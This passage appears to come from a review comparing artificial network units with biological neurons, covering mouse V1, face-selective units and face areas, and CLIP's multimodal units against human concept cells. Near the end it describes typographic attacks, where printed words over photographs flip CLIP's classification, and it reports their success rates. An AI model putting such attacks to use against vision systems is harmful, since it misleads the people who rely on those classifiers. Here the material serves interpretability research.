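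We know much less about how the neurons are wired than about how the units are. Ding and colleagues used the MICrONS dataset, which combines recordings from one mouse with an electron-microscope map of the connections between its neurons. They gave each neuron a diversity index, which is near 0 for a simple cell and near 1 for a complex cell, and examined 706 connected pairs. On average, the receiving neuron's index was 0.16 higher than the sending neuron's. When they compared sending neurons with neighbours that could have connected to them but had not, the difference was 0.14. This is modest evidence that neurons combine less tolerant inputs into more tolerant responses, an idea that goes back to Hubel and Wiesel. It does not show whether a two-part neuron has one set of inputs for fine patterns and another for coarse ones, as the network units do.

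The mouse results add little to what was known about the fifteen units, because the drawings and weights had already shown what the units detect. The results are more informative about why a network would learn such a feature. Photographers often blur the background, so a network trained on photographs might learn to detect blur only because cameras produce it. Laboratory mice do not grow up looking at photographs, so if their neurons respond to the same kind of border, it is more likely that frequency differences also help to find objects in real scenes.

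### Mouse, primate and twin

The findings may not hold in primates. The inputs that most excite mouse V1 neurons have complex spatial structures, unlike the striped patches of the Gabor model. Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues point to this difference between the species in *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*. A network's first layer resembles monkey V1, whereas these mouse neurons resemble units a few layers later. Finding two-part neurons in mouse V1 is therefore no reason to expect them in monkey V1, and Ding and colleagues call for a comparison with primates. People often see the finer of two regions as the object and the coarser as the background, but this is evidence about perception, not about single neurons.

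Another difficulty is that the twin, like InceptionV1, is a convolutional network. The two may share features because of their similar design, even if the neurons lack those features. The twin also learned from neurons' responses to photographs from ImageNet, which is also used to train image classifiers. A twin can predict a neuron's responses to such photographs well and still compute them differently from the neuron.

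Ding and colleagues repeated the synthesis with different starting images, newly trained models and a different network architecture. They also measured variety by the predicted responses of the whole population instead of by pixels, and tried a very different synthesis procedure. In a sample of 97 neurons, the new images resembled the original images for the same neuron much more than those for other neurons. In three further mice, they trained a recurrent network on responses to films and used its predictions to train a new image model. The varied images from that model produced 80 per cent of the peak response in the animals.

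These checks make it unlikely that the two-part structure is an artifact of one particular model, and the recordings from the second day confirm that images built on this structure excite real neurons. The evidence for the frequency preference is less direct. For natural patches placed in one part of the receptive field, frequency correlated only weakly with the twin's predicted responses (median correlations of −0.14 for the fixed part and 0.09 for the variable part). The preference was much clearer in the grating test, so showing those gratings to the mice would be the most useful next experiment.

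## Face-selective units and the brain's face areas

In the last comparison, researchers did not use the same test on the mouse neurons and the network units. Face research has a standard test called a *localiser*, a short experiment that finds which parts of a brain respond more to one category of picture than to others. Researchers can run nearly the same experiment on a network.

### Locating a face area in a brain

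*CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* (2025) describes a typical human localiser. Three volunteers in an fMRI scanner kept their eyes on a red dot while pictures appeared for 0.4 seconds each, in blocks of twelve from a single category. For each voxel, the experimenters compared the response to faces with the response to bodies, written characters, places and objects, and calculated a t statistic, which is the difference divided by its uncertainty. They counted a cluster of voxels with high values as a face area if it overlapped a region where earlier studies had found face areas in other people. The best-known face area is the fusiform face area (FFA), on the underside of the brain. The experimenters used other contrasts in the same recordings to locate a place area (PPA) and a body area (EBA).

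In macaques, localisers have revealed several *face patches* in inferior temporal cortex (IT), and physiologists have recorded from single neurons inside them. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues summarise the findings in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*. Neurons in PL, the patch furthest back, respond to parts of faces. Neurons in ML, further forward, respond to whole faces seen from a particular angle. Neurons in AL respond similarly to a view and its mirror image, such as the left and right profiles, and neurons in AM respond to a particular person's face from almost any angle. The same localiser identifies all these patches, although their neurons respond to different aspects of faces.

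### The same test on network units

To run a localiser on a network, a researcher shows it the same kinds of picture and keeps the units that respond more to faces than to other things. Lu and Wang (2025), for example, used this method in *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks* to look for units selective for faces, bodies, places and words. Units in an ordinary network have no position on a cortical sheet, so the researcher lacks the safeguard of discarding isolated units outside the expected region.

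The result also depends heavily on the threshold. One common rule requires the average response to faces to be at least twice the average response to other pictures. Another uses the measure

d′ = (mean for faces − mean for other pictures) / √((σ_f² + σ_o²)/2)

where σ_f and σ_o are the standard deviations of the unit's responses to faces and to other pictures. These rules can disagree completely, as two imaginary units show:

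| Unit | Mean for faces | Mean for others | Standard deviation (both) | Ratio | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.0 |

Unit A passes the ratio rule, but its responses vary so much that a single response is weak evidence of whether the picture showed a face. Unit B fails the rule, although it separates faces from other pictures much better.

In *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, Lado and Dobs (2025) applied four measures of face selectivity to one trained network. The ratio rule classed up to 20 per cent of the units in a layer as face-selective, while a d′ threshold of 0.65 and two significance tests each classed at most 3 per cent. When they combined each channel's outputs across all positions, d′ classed the most channels as face-selective, up to 35 per cent.

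A significance test also becomes easier to pass as the number of pictures grows, so a highly significant preference can be small. With 200 faces and 200 other pictures, a unit reaches P < 0.001 with a d′ of only about 0.33, whereas with 20 of each it needs a d′ of about 1. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports 339 face-selective units in a network whose training encouraged neighbouring units to respond alike, so that selective units could cluster as they do in cortex. These units preferred faces to every other category with P < 0.001, but their d′ was 0.36. If the responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen face would excite such a unit more than a randomly chosen non-face about 60 per cent of the time.

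### Face units in untrained networks

The dispute about whether networks need training to have face-selective units centres on the choice of threshold. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and showed it grey pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. They counted each position in a channel as a separate unit, so the fifth layer had 43,264 units. A unit qualified as face-selective if it responded significantly more to 200 faces than to 200 pictures of each other kind, with P < 0.001 and no correction for the number of units tested. Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 units per network qualified in that layer, or about 0.6 per cent.

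Chance cannot explain so many face-selective units. If no unit distinguished faces from flowers, about 22 of the 43,264 would still pass that one comparison in favour of faces, and fewer would pass all of them. The units also responded more to faces than to other pictures in four sets that Baek and colleagues had not used to select them. They responded less when a face's parts were rearranged or only its texture was kept, so their response depended on something like a face's overall layout. A simple classifier that used only the face-selective units could separate faces from other pictures almost as well as one that used the whole layer.

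But other objects had selective units too. In one analysis, Baek and colleagues counted 465 units for faces, 772 for horns, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands. When they tested untrained networks on the thousand ImageNet classes, they found selective units for 39 of them. Classes tended to have more selective units when their pictures produced responses that were similar to one another and different from the responses to other pictures. Baek and colleagues suggest that objects with a simple, distinctive shape are more likely to get selective units by chance. A face seen from the front has such a shape, and among tens of thousands of random combinations of light and dark regions, some will happen to fit it.

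Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in a conference abstract, *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*. They ran a standard human localiser on 35 networks and found robust category-selective units in all the trained ones, but not in untrained ones.

Much depends on the meaning of "robust", which the abstract does not define. Suppose that an untrained layer has 1,000 units whose d′ values for faces form a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.15. About 14 of them will exceed 0.33, the level that passes a significance test with 200 pictures per class, and almost certainly none will exceed 0.65. Now suppose that a trained layer has five units with a d′ of 1 and 995 with no preference. At a threshold of 0.33, the untrained layer has more face units than the trained one (about 14 versus five), but at 0.65 only the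 trained layer has any.

Some of Baek and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they trained AlexNet on ImageNet with an added class of faces, the network had fewer face units than before training, but those units were more selective. They interpret this to mean that training sharpens the strongly tuned units and removes the weakly tuned ones.

Thresholds cannot explain everything, because Baek and colleagues also found that training on ordinary ImageNet, which contains faces but has no label for them, made the face units less selective, possibly because a network adapted to colour photographs responds poorly to test pictures of grey objects on artificial backgrounds. The comparison categories also matter. A random unit that prefers faces to horns, flowers, chairs and hands could fail a human localiser because it responds just as strongly to written characters or places, which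 Baek's set did not include.

How researchers count units could also produce both results. Baek and colleagues treated positions separately because units with the same filter often had different selectivity at different positions. Averaging each channel over its 169 positions, as interpretability researchers often do, may remove the preference for faces. But Baek and colleagues also report that individual units kept this preference over a fairly wide range of face positions and sizes, so the units are not merely responding to one spot in a carefully centred picture.

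Lado and Dobs provide the most direct evidence that the choice of selectivity measure matters. From the middle layers onward, their measures agreed less with one another in an untrained network than in a trained one, so the choice has more influence on which units a researcher identifies as face-selective when the network is untrained. A reviewer had already raised a similar objection to *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, which reported reduced but surviving face selectivity in an AlexNet that had never seen faces during training. In a public review, the reviewer criticized the paper's "fragile definitions of face-selectivity" and asked for the result to be repeated with several sets of starting weights.

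Both sides could be right about what they measured. Untrained networks contain units with a weak preference for grey, centred faces over a few other objects. Nobody has shown that these units would still count as face-selective under a strict threshold and with a wider choice of pictures. A researcher who attributes a network's face units to its training should therefore run the same localiser on an untrained copy.

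### Separate units for faces and objects

Removing units gives better evidence that they belong to a system for faces than measuring their selectivity does. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise individual people, to recognise objects, or to do both. Networks trained on only one task were poor at the other. Those trained on both developed partly distinct systems for faces and objects, although nothing in the design required it. Dobs and colleagues also found varying degrees of separation for other categories.

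They identified the face system by ablating filters and measuring the loss of accuracy. In *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, Miao and Dobs (2025) report results for one of these networks, which had learned to recognise 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object. They selected the 20 per cent of filters in the last convolutional layer whose removal hurt face recognition most. Switching these off reduced accuracy on faces from 92.5 to 30.5 per cent. Switching off the corresponding filters for objects reduced accuracy on objects from 52.3 to 21.2 per cent. According to Lado and Dobs, removing the face filters selectively impairs face recognition.

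Something similar happens in monkeys. When experimenters silenced patch ML with a drug, the animals became worse at detecting faces but not bodies or objects. Although the network had to identify individual faces and the monkeys only had to detect a face, both systems have parts that matter much more for faces than for other things.

The specialised face filters are replaceable: when Miao and Dobs retrained the network with them permanently off, its face recognition recovered completely. They did not determine whether new face-selective units had replaced the filters or whether the network had spread face processing across more units.

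A localiser might not have found the same filters. Lado and Dobs ranked the channels in the last convolutional layer by each of their four selectivity measures and compared the rankings with the effects of removing each channel. The ratio rule gave the closest match, with an absolute correlation of only 0.29. But when they selected equal numbers of channels by each measure, all the selections gave similar accuracy at telling 100 people apart.

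The units that pass a localiser can be connected and useful as a group, even though a single unit's score is a poor guide to how much it contributes. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) used a localiser to choose face-selective units and silenced them together. Categories that had activated those units more strongly lost more accuracy, with a correlation of magnitude 0.61. Silencing only the face units in the first five layers also greatly weakened the next layer's response to faces relative to its response to other categories.

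*Testing the Possible Origins of Category Selectivity in the Brain* found face-selective, place-selective and food-selective patterns of activity in networks that had learned from photographs without labels. Across pictures, the strengths of the face and place patterns each had a correlation of 0.6 with the matching pattern in human fMRI recordings, and the food pattern had a correlation of 0.5. Learning from natural photographs, without being trained to recognise people, is evidently enough to produce a preference for faces, so that preference is weaker evidence that a network processes faces as people do.

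### Mirror-image views

A closer likeness concerns the tuning of face neurons to the angle of the head. A neuron in patch AL may respond strongly to both profiles and weakly to the front of the face. Farzmahdi and colleagues looked for the same *mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning* in AlexNet, which they tested with computer-generated objects turned to nine angles from −90° to +90°. For each pair of views j and k, they measured D(j, k), the difference between the layer's responses to the two. They then calculated

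index = correlation between D(j, k) and D(j, k*)

where k* is the mirror image of view k, and they left out the frontal view because reflection does not change it. If a layer treats left and right views as interchangeable, swapping one for the other leaves the differences the same and the index is close to 1. If a layer responds alike to every view, as AM roughly does, only noise remains and the index is close to 0.

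The index for faces stayed below 0.1 throughout AlexNet's convolutional layers and jumped above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer, whose units take input from every position in the image. An untrained AlexNet showed no such jump, so the increase depends on training, unlike the weak face preferences that Baek and colleagues reported.

Farzmahdi and colleagues explain it in two steps. Training on objects with matching left and right halves makes the convolutional layers *reflection-equivariant*, which means that mirroring the picture mirrors the map of activity. A later layer then adds up the activity over all positions, which removes the difference between a map and its mirror image. An imaginary channel with four positions shows how this works:

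| View | Outputs from left to right | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Left profile | 0, 0, 3, 9 | 12 |
| Front | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 6 |
| Right profile | 9, 3, 0, 0 | 12 |

The sum is twice as large for either profile as for the front view, although no part of the calculation compares the left view with the right.

To test the second step, Farzmahdi and colleagues replaced the fully connected layer with a plain average over positions. The index was nearly the same, so the jump doesn't depend on a special pattern of weights in that layer. A vision transformer, a network that does not use convolution, did not show the same effect.

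The explanation also applies to objects other than faces. Chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals showed the same jump. Cars and boats had a high index from the first layer onward, because their fronts and backs look roughly alike, as do their two sides. Fruits and flowers, which have no clear plane of symmetry, had a low index throughout. The effect appears even in networks trained on pictures without faces.

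The match with AL is real, and without physiology the researchers probably wouldn't have looked for this property. But a researcher who tested only faces could have concluded that the network, like the monkey, had a dedicated stage for processing them, when the tuning actually comes from an operation that the network applies to everything. The match also doesn't show that AL works in the same way, because two earlier models with quite different learning rules and tasks also produced mirror-symmetric tuning. Farzmahdi and colleagues predict that neurons outside the face patches, at a similar stage of IT, will show the same tuning for other symmetrical objects. Testing this could help determine whether AL works as the network does.

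### A match at the front and none in the middle

The strongest comparison with the monkey patches, *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing* (Raman and Hosoya, 2020), repeated four published monkey experiments on the same set of units, mostly with the original kinds of stimuli. These were the face-selective units in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 2,622 people.

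Some of these experiments separate the *shape* of a face, given by the positions of landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, from its *appearance*, the pattern of light and colour that remains once every face has the same shape. Raman and Hosoya summarised a unit's preference as (S − A)/(S + A), where S and A measure how strongly its response depends on shape and on appearance. A positive score means shape has the stronger effect. Neurons in ML average 0.29, so a typical one depends nearly twice as strongly on shape as on appearance, while neurons in AM average −0.19.

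| Property | Layers most like ML (middle) | Layers most like AM (anterior) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning to view and identity | Intermediate | Top |
| Tolerance to size | Top | Top |
| Shape or appearance | First | Intermediate to top |
| Features of cartoon faces | Lower | Not compared |
| Contrast between parts of a face | None | Not compared |

The network's top layer matched AM reasonably well throughout. It was tuned more to appearance than to shape, with an average score of −0.27, and kept some of its tuning when the head turned. Its units responded more strongly to faces than to objects down to a quarter of the full image size, compared with an eighth for the monkey patches.

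No single layer matched ML. The layers closest to ML on view differed from it on shape, and the first layer, which was closest on shape, differed greatly on size. For the contrast test, Raman and Hosoya used mosaic faces with eleven parts, each a different shade of grey. Most ML neurons respond to particular contrasts involving the eyes or nose, but most of the network's units responded to contrasts involving the forehead, the largest part of the mosaic. No layer resembled ML more than expected by chance.

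Raman and Hosoya found the same pattern in a much deeper face-recognition network and in six variants of their own network, so the mismatch doesn't depend on one design. An AlexNet trained on ordinary photographs, and even one trained on flowers, partly resembled AM, though both were less tolerant of changes in view. Part of the match therefore comes from learning to classify pictures of any kind.

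One possible explanation is that ML contains several groups of neurons and each monkey experiment sampled a different one. In that case, several layers together might correspond to ML. Raman and Hosoya acknowledge this possibility but suspect that the brain's face system does more than identify people. A classifier can ignore the shape of a face if appearance is enough to identify the person, but an animal may need shape for other purposes.

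They also doubt that all their face-selective units are selective for faces as such. A low-layer unit that detects a small pattern of light and dark could pass the usual threshold because faces tend to contain that pattern, for example around the eyes.

### Human category areas and the limits of a localiser

Dipani and Ratan Murty compared category-selective network units with human brains, using photographs that had not been used to select the units. They used eight people's responses to 515 pictures from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in nine category-selective brain areas. *MindSimulator* (2025) notes that the dataset's face, body, place and word areas come from localiser experiments, so researchers had selected both the brain areas and the network units by their category preferences.

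| Median correlation over nine category areas | Between people | Between networks and people |
|---|---|---|
| Average response of the area to each picture | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Pattern of responses within the area | 0.47 | 0.21 |

For average responses, the networks reached about four-fifths of the correlation between one person and another, but for response patterns they reached less than half. No network matched the human figure on either measure. The figure of 0.56 is close to the correlations of 0.5 and 0.6 that *Testing the Possible Origins of Category Selectivity in the Brain* used as evidence of similarity. Comparing brains with each other shows how much higher such a correlation could be.

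A network can match a brain area's average responses without matching its response patterns. Suppose a brain area with two voxels responds to one face with 10 and 2, to another face with 2 and 10, and to a chair with 1 and 1. A network with two units responds to each face with 6 and 6, and to the chair with 1 and 1. The averages are 6, 6 and 1 in both systems, so both easily pass a face localiser, but only the brain area's responses distinguish the two faces.

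Dipani and Ratan Murty found several consistent differences between the network's units and the brain areas. Human FFA responds about equally to human and animal faces, but the network's face units did not. The place area PPA responds less to a scene when there are people in it, and the body area EBA is only weakly sensitive to clothing, but the network's place and body units did not show these properties. Clothing is a plausible source of error because a network can learn from either the body or the clothes in nearly every photograph of a clothed person, and a localiser that compares bodies with houses or tools cannot separate the two.

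They also found that the selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the corresponding brain areas. A researcher who labels a few units "the network's FFA" may therefore miss much of what makes the network a useful model of FFA. This is only a conference abstract, and its medians combine areas for several categories, so they may understate or overstate how well networks match the face areas.

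Trained networks do have units for faces, and the ablation results show that some networks depend on them. Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, also report that networks trained to recognise faces reproduce many classic effects in human face perception. But a localiser shows only that a unit responds more strongly to faces than to the other pictures in the set, and many different codes produce that pattern.

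Physiologists recording from face patch PL in the monkey brain found many cells that passed the standard test for face selectivity. Nearly all of these cells depended on a single eye within the outline of a face. A picture with only that eye in the outline excited them almost as strongly as a whole face, even when the eye was in the wrong place. A researcher who finds a "face unit" in a network can test it with the same pictures, along with animal faces and faces turned to different angles.

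## CLIP's multimodal units and human concept cells

Neurons in the monkey's face patch AM respond to one person's face from almost any angle. Some neurons in the human brain, called *concept cells*, also respond to drawings of a person and to the person's written name. In 2021 a team at OpenAI described units that seem to do the same in CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions.

### Recordings from patients

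Concept cells are in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. This region receives signals from the top of the ventral stream and helps to form lasting memories. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes there to find where seizures start in people whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs, and researchers can use these electrodes to record from single neurons. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) worked with eight such patients, whose electrodes were placed solely according to medical need.

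Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. The experimenters noted which pictures made any neuron fire. Later they showed three to eight different pictures of each of those people or things, repeating each picture six times.

They recorded 993 signals, 343 from single neurons and 650 from small groups of neurons whose spikes they could not separate. They counted a response only if the median spike count was at least two and exceeded the average before the picture appeared by five standard deviations. By this rule, 132 signals responded to at least one picture, and these responded to an average of only 2.8 per cent of the pictures.

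One neuron in a patient's hippocampus responded to all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and to none of the other 80 pictures. It fired about five spikes for each of those seven pictures and hardly fired otherwise. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the words "Halle Berry". It did not respond to other people dressed as Catwoman.

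Quian Quiroga and colleagues tested how many signals were like this by calculating the chance that a random picture of the preferred person would produce more spikes than a random picture of anything else. This chance is 0.5 for a signal with no preference and 1 for a signal with a perfect preference. Fifty-one of the 132 signals scored higher for their preferred person than for any of 99 random groups of pictures, with a median score of 0.94. Only eight signals showed the best-known property of concept cells, which is responding to a person or thing and to its written name but to no other name.

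Some of the neurons also respond to speech. *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009) reports responses to spoken names, and Rey, Gori and colleagues measured these responses more closely in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (2020). They presented six patients with three pictures of each person, the written name and the name spoken by a computer, each 30 times. In 47 cases, a signal responded to a particular person or thing. It responded consistently across the pictures in 77 per cent of these cases, but to the pictures and both forms of the name in only 28 per cent. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a neuron in the amygdala that responded to a picture of a banana, the written word and the smell.

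### Why a concept cell is not a grandmother cell

A *grandmother cell* is a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one thing, such as one's grandmother. Quian Quiroga and colleagues give three reasons for not interpreting the neurons they recorded as grandmother cells. Some of the neurons responded to two people. Half an hour of pictures covers a tiny part of what a person knows. And if each neuron responded to only one thing, the experimenters would very rarely have happened to show it the right picture.

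Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this reasoning into an estimate. Let *a* be the fraction of all the things a person knows that make a given neuron fire. If the neuron responds to k of S pictures, and every value of *a* was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

f(a) = (S + 1) · C(S, k) · aᵏ · (1 − a)^(S−k)

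where C(S, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures from S. For a neuron that responds to one picture in 100, the curve peaks at 1 per cent. A person who recognises 20,000 things would then have about 200 that excite this neuron.

An estimate from one neuron is very uncertain, so Waydo and colleagues combined 1,425 signals from 11 patients, including the many signals that never showed a response. The average value of *a* was 0.54 per cent. An adult can recognise perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 objects, so each neuron would respond to about 50 to 150 of them. Since the region has around a billion neurons, each object would activate about five million.

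Such a neuron can easily look like a grandmother cell. If *a* is 0.54 per cent and the patient sees 88 unrelated pictures, about 62 per cent of the neurons will respond to none of them, 30 per cent to exactly one and 8 per cent to more than one. Nearly four-fifths of the neurons that respond at all will therefore appear to respond to only one thing, although each responds to around a hundred.

The estimate depends on the assumption that all the recorded neurons help to represent objects. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive signals, the average rose to 0.9 per cent. But electrodes miss silent neurons, and the patients saw familiar things, which may excite more neurons than unfamiliar ones. Both make the estimate too high, and Waydo and colleagues regard it as an upper limit. They also consider whether the neurons signal how recent or familiar something is. Each might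 then respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is tracking at the time.

Some researchers still defend grandmother cells. *An extension of the localist representation theory* argues that the brain uses them widely, and cites a neuron that responded to the television host Oprah Winfrey in pictures, writing and speech. But that neuron also responded, less strongly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg, and the Aniston neuron later responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the series *Friends*. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) suggests that such a neuron may represent a related idea that the picture brings to mind, rather than the person in it.

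### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million pictures with captions from the internet. During training, they compare a batch of pictures with all the captions in the batch, and the weights change so that each picture's numbers agree better with those of its own caption than with those of the others. If sᵢⱼ is the agreement between picture i and caption j, the error for picture i is

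Lᵢ = −log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) )

For example, if a picture scores 4 with its own caption and 1 and 0 with two others, the fraction is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94, and the error is small. If it scores 1 with all three, the fraction is one-third and the error is much larger. A similar term compares each caption with all the pictures.

Training CLIP to match pictures with captions encourages its image network to represent very different pictures similarly. A photograph of Spider-Man, a page from a comic and a poster with his name on it may all have captions that mention him. The image network receives only the picture, so it must get the same information from a costume, a drawing or printed letters. It can learn to read words in pictures without separate training because reading them helps match the picture to the right caption.

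### What the OpenAI team found

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network. For each unit, they examined feature visualisations and the photographs and images of English words that activated it most strongly. Unit 244 responded to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and spiders, and to the written word "spider". They compared it with a unit in InceptionV1 that detects people, which responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

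Other units responded to Lady Gaga, happiness, Australia, Christmas or the colour yellow. The yellow unit also responded to the words "banana" and "lemon". *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) cites another study that found units for death and for music, each of which responded to pictures that did not look alike.

The team tested a few units more thoroughly. For a Donald Trump unit, they collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand. Of the images that raised its activation more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90 per cent were related to Trump. The unit responded more weakly to his colleagues Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. The team checked most units much more quickly. In a sample of 50, they judged 76 per cent to be interpretable, 18 per cent to respond to several unrelated things, and 6 per cent to be unexplained.

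CLIP also recognises most people and many places without a dedicated unit. OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco unit, although they report that CLIP can often identify photographs of the city. They also found no Jennifer Aniston unit, though a unit for *Friends* responds to her.

The comparison with the brain came after the discovery. According to the article's list of contributions, two members of the team identified the Spider-Man unit from the photographs that activated it, and a third connected it to concept cells. As with the high-low frequency detectors, the match could still be accidental, because the team had many units to choose from.

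### How the units differ from concept cells

Nobody has given CLIP and human concept cells the same test. The well-known comparison pairs a human neuron that responds to Halle Berry with a CLIP unit that responds to Spider-Man, but the CLIP unit also responds to spiders. The match would be closer if the Halle Berry neuron also responded to berries. The shared word may not be the only reason for the unit's response, since spiders are part of Spider-Man's story. The influence of spelling is harder to dismiss in other units, such as one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues suspect that such ideas first overlapped as written words, though they have not ruled out coincidence.

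CLIP's person units respond most strongly to one person and progressively less to people more weakly associated with that person, whereas Rey and colleagues found that concept cells have a nearly all-or-none response. When one of these neurons responded to pictures of two different people, the strengths of its responses differed significantly in only 14 per cent of pairs. Noise in the spike counts can hide small differences, but probably not a gradient as steep as the Trump unit's.

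CLIP's units seem less selective than human concept cells partly because they have been tested more thoroughly. The OpenAI team could search millions of images for anything that activated a unit, whereas a patient sees about a hundred pictures. If Waydo's estimate is right, a neuron that seems to respond only to Halle Berry would also respond to dozens of other things that the patient was never shown.

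Concept cells and CLIP's multimodal units also have different roles in their systems. Concept cells start to fire about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, long after activity has spread through inferior temporal cortex. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that people who have lost the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. CLIP's units, by contrast, help to produce its answer in a single forward pass. A simple classifier that used an average of three units per category put the correct ImageNet label among its top five guesses 56.4 per cent of the time. In another test, artificially raising the activity of single units while CLIP processed a blank image increased its score for the matching emotion word.

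Concept cells also depend on what a particular person has learned. The 2009 recordings indicate that a new response can form within a day or two. In the 2005 study, one patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and a group of the patient's neurons responded to pictures of both and to the words "Sydney Opera". The buildings' similar appearance might explain the response to the pictures, but not to the words. CLIP's units, by contrast, reflect captions written by millions of people, and the model's weights stay fixed after training.

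The InceptionV1 unit suggests that learning from photographs and labels alone does not produce this likeness, although Goh and colleagues acknowledge that earlier networks may contain similar units that nobody has found. Captions seem to matter more than the exact training method, because a version of CLIP that learned to predict the words of captions had similar units. People wrote those captions and used the same name for a person in a photograph and in a drawing, so part of CLIP's likeness to the human brain came from how people label what they see.

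Goh and colleagues avoid the term "concept neurons", which they think "might encourage people to overinterpret" the units. They instead compare the units to topics, such as those language models learn from words that tend to occur together.

### Labels that change the answer

A unit that responds to both a thing and its name might represent the thing itself, or it might only add up evidence from images and text. Putting the wrong label on an object helps to distinguish these possibilities. A system that represents the object itself should still recognise a mislabelled apple as an apple, but one that only adds up evidence can misidentify it if the label provides stronger evidence than the apple's appearance.

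The OpenAI team found that handwritten false labels for ordinary objects often changed CLIP's answer. They call this a *typographic attack*. To measure how often it works, they printed a word eight times over each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted a success when the word's target became the top answer. They excluded photographs that CLIP had already assigned to the target.

| Printed text | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
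|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The best attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Without printed text, the classifier identified 74.2 per cent of the photographs correctly. The team had searched for effective words, so an arbitrary label would probably work less often. The attack rates are also for printed text, not for handwritten labels stuck on objects.

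The attacks show that CLIP does more than match letters, since "meow" does not appear in "Siamese cat" and dollar signs do not appear in "piggy bank". The team found these attacks by looking for units that responded both to a kind of object and to related text, such as a finance unit that responds to piggy banks and to "$$$". Such a unit connects a picture with its subject, but its output does not record whether it responded to an object or a word, and the rest of the network often fails to recover the difference.

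Concept cells might not pass this test on their own either. The Halle Berry neuron responded to her name, so it would probably respond to a name tag on someone else. The patient would still know the person was not Halle Berry, because the brain has other information about what it sees. The neurons themselves may carry some of that information. Rey and colleagues found that responses to names started later than responses to pictures. When a neuron responded to both a picture and the written name of the same person, the two responses differed significantly in strength in 35 per cent of pairs and in timing in 44 per cent. For two pictures of the same person, the figures were 20 and 8 per cent.

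Misleading words affect people too. In the Stroop test, people are slower and make more mistakes when they name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour. CLIP cannot take more time over a difficult example, and Goh and colleagues found that it had a very high error rate on this task.

The idea for the attack came from watching CLIP use text to classify images, not from neuroscience. The comparison with concept cells could even have hidden the problem, since those neurons seem abstract because they respond to written names. The same response is a weakness in a network that has to identify objects.

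### CLIP and the human hippocampus

*Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether CLIP resembles the hippocampus, a region where concept cells occur. The study used fMRI recordings of five people who had seen 50 photographs 35 times each. It compared networks with brain regions by representational similarity analysis, which tests whether the pairs of photographs that produce similar responses in a network also do so in a brain region.

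Across all voxels in the hippocampus, one person's differences had no correlation with another's (an average of −0.012). Agreement between people rose above chance when Choksi and colleagues kept only the 30 voxels with the strongest responses, but it disappeared when they added many more.

In these 30 voxels, networks trained on pictures together with text or sound matched the brain significantly better as a group than networks trained on pictures or text alone. No comparison between individual networks was significant, including CLIP against a similar network trained only on pictures. The group advantage was also significant in the fusiform region, part of the visual system, so it may have little to do with concept cells. Choksi and colleagues say that concept cells make up only about 5 per cent of recorded neurons, and fMRI cannot isolate them. The study also did not compare pictures of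 a thing with its written name.

Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues, in *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks*, set a stricter standard for electrode recordings. They count a site as combining vision and language only if a network trained on both predicts its activity better than a vision network, a language network or a linear combination of the two. Without the last comparison, a multimodal network could predict the activity better merely because it contains both kinds of information, even if no neuron at the site connects a face with a name.

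## Class-selective units and what removing them shows

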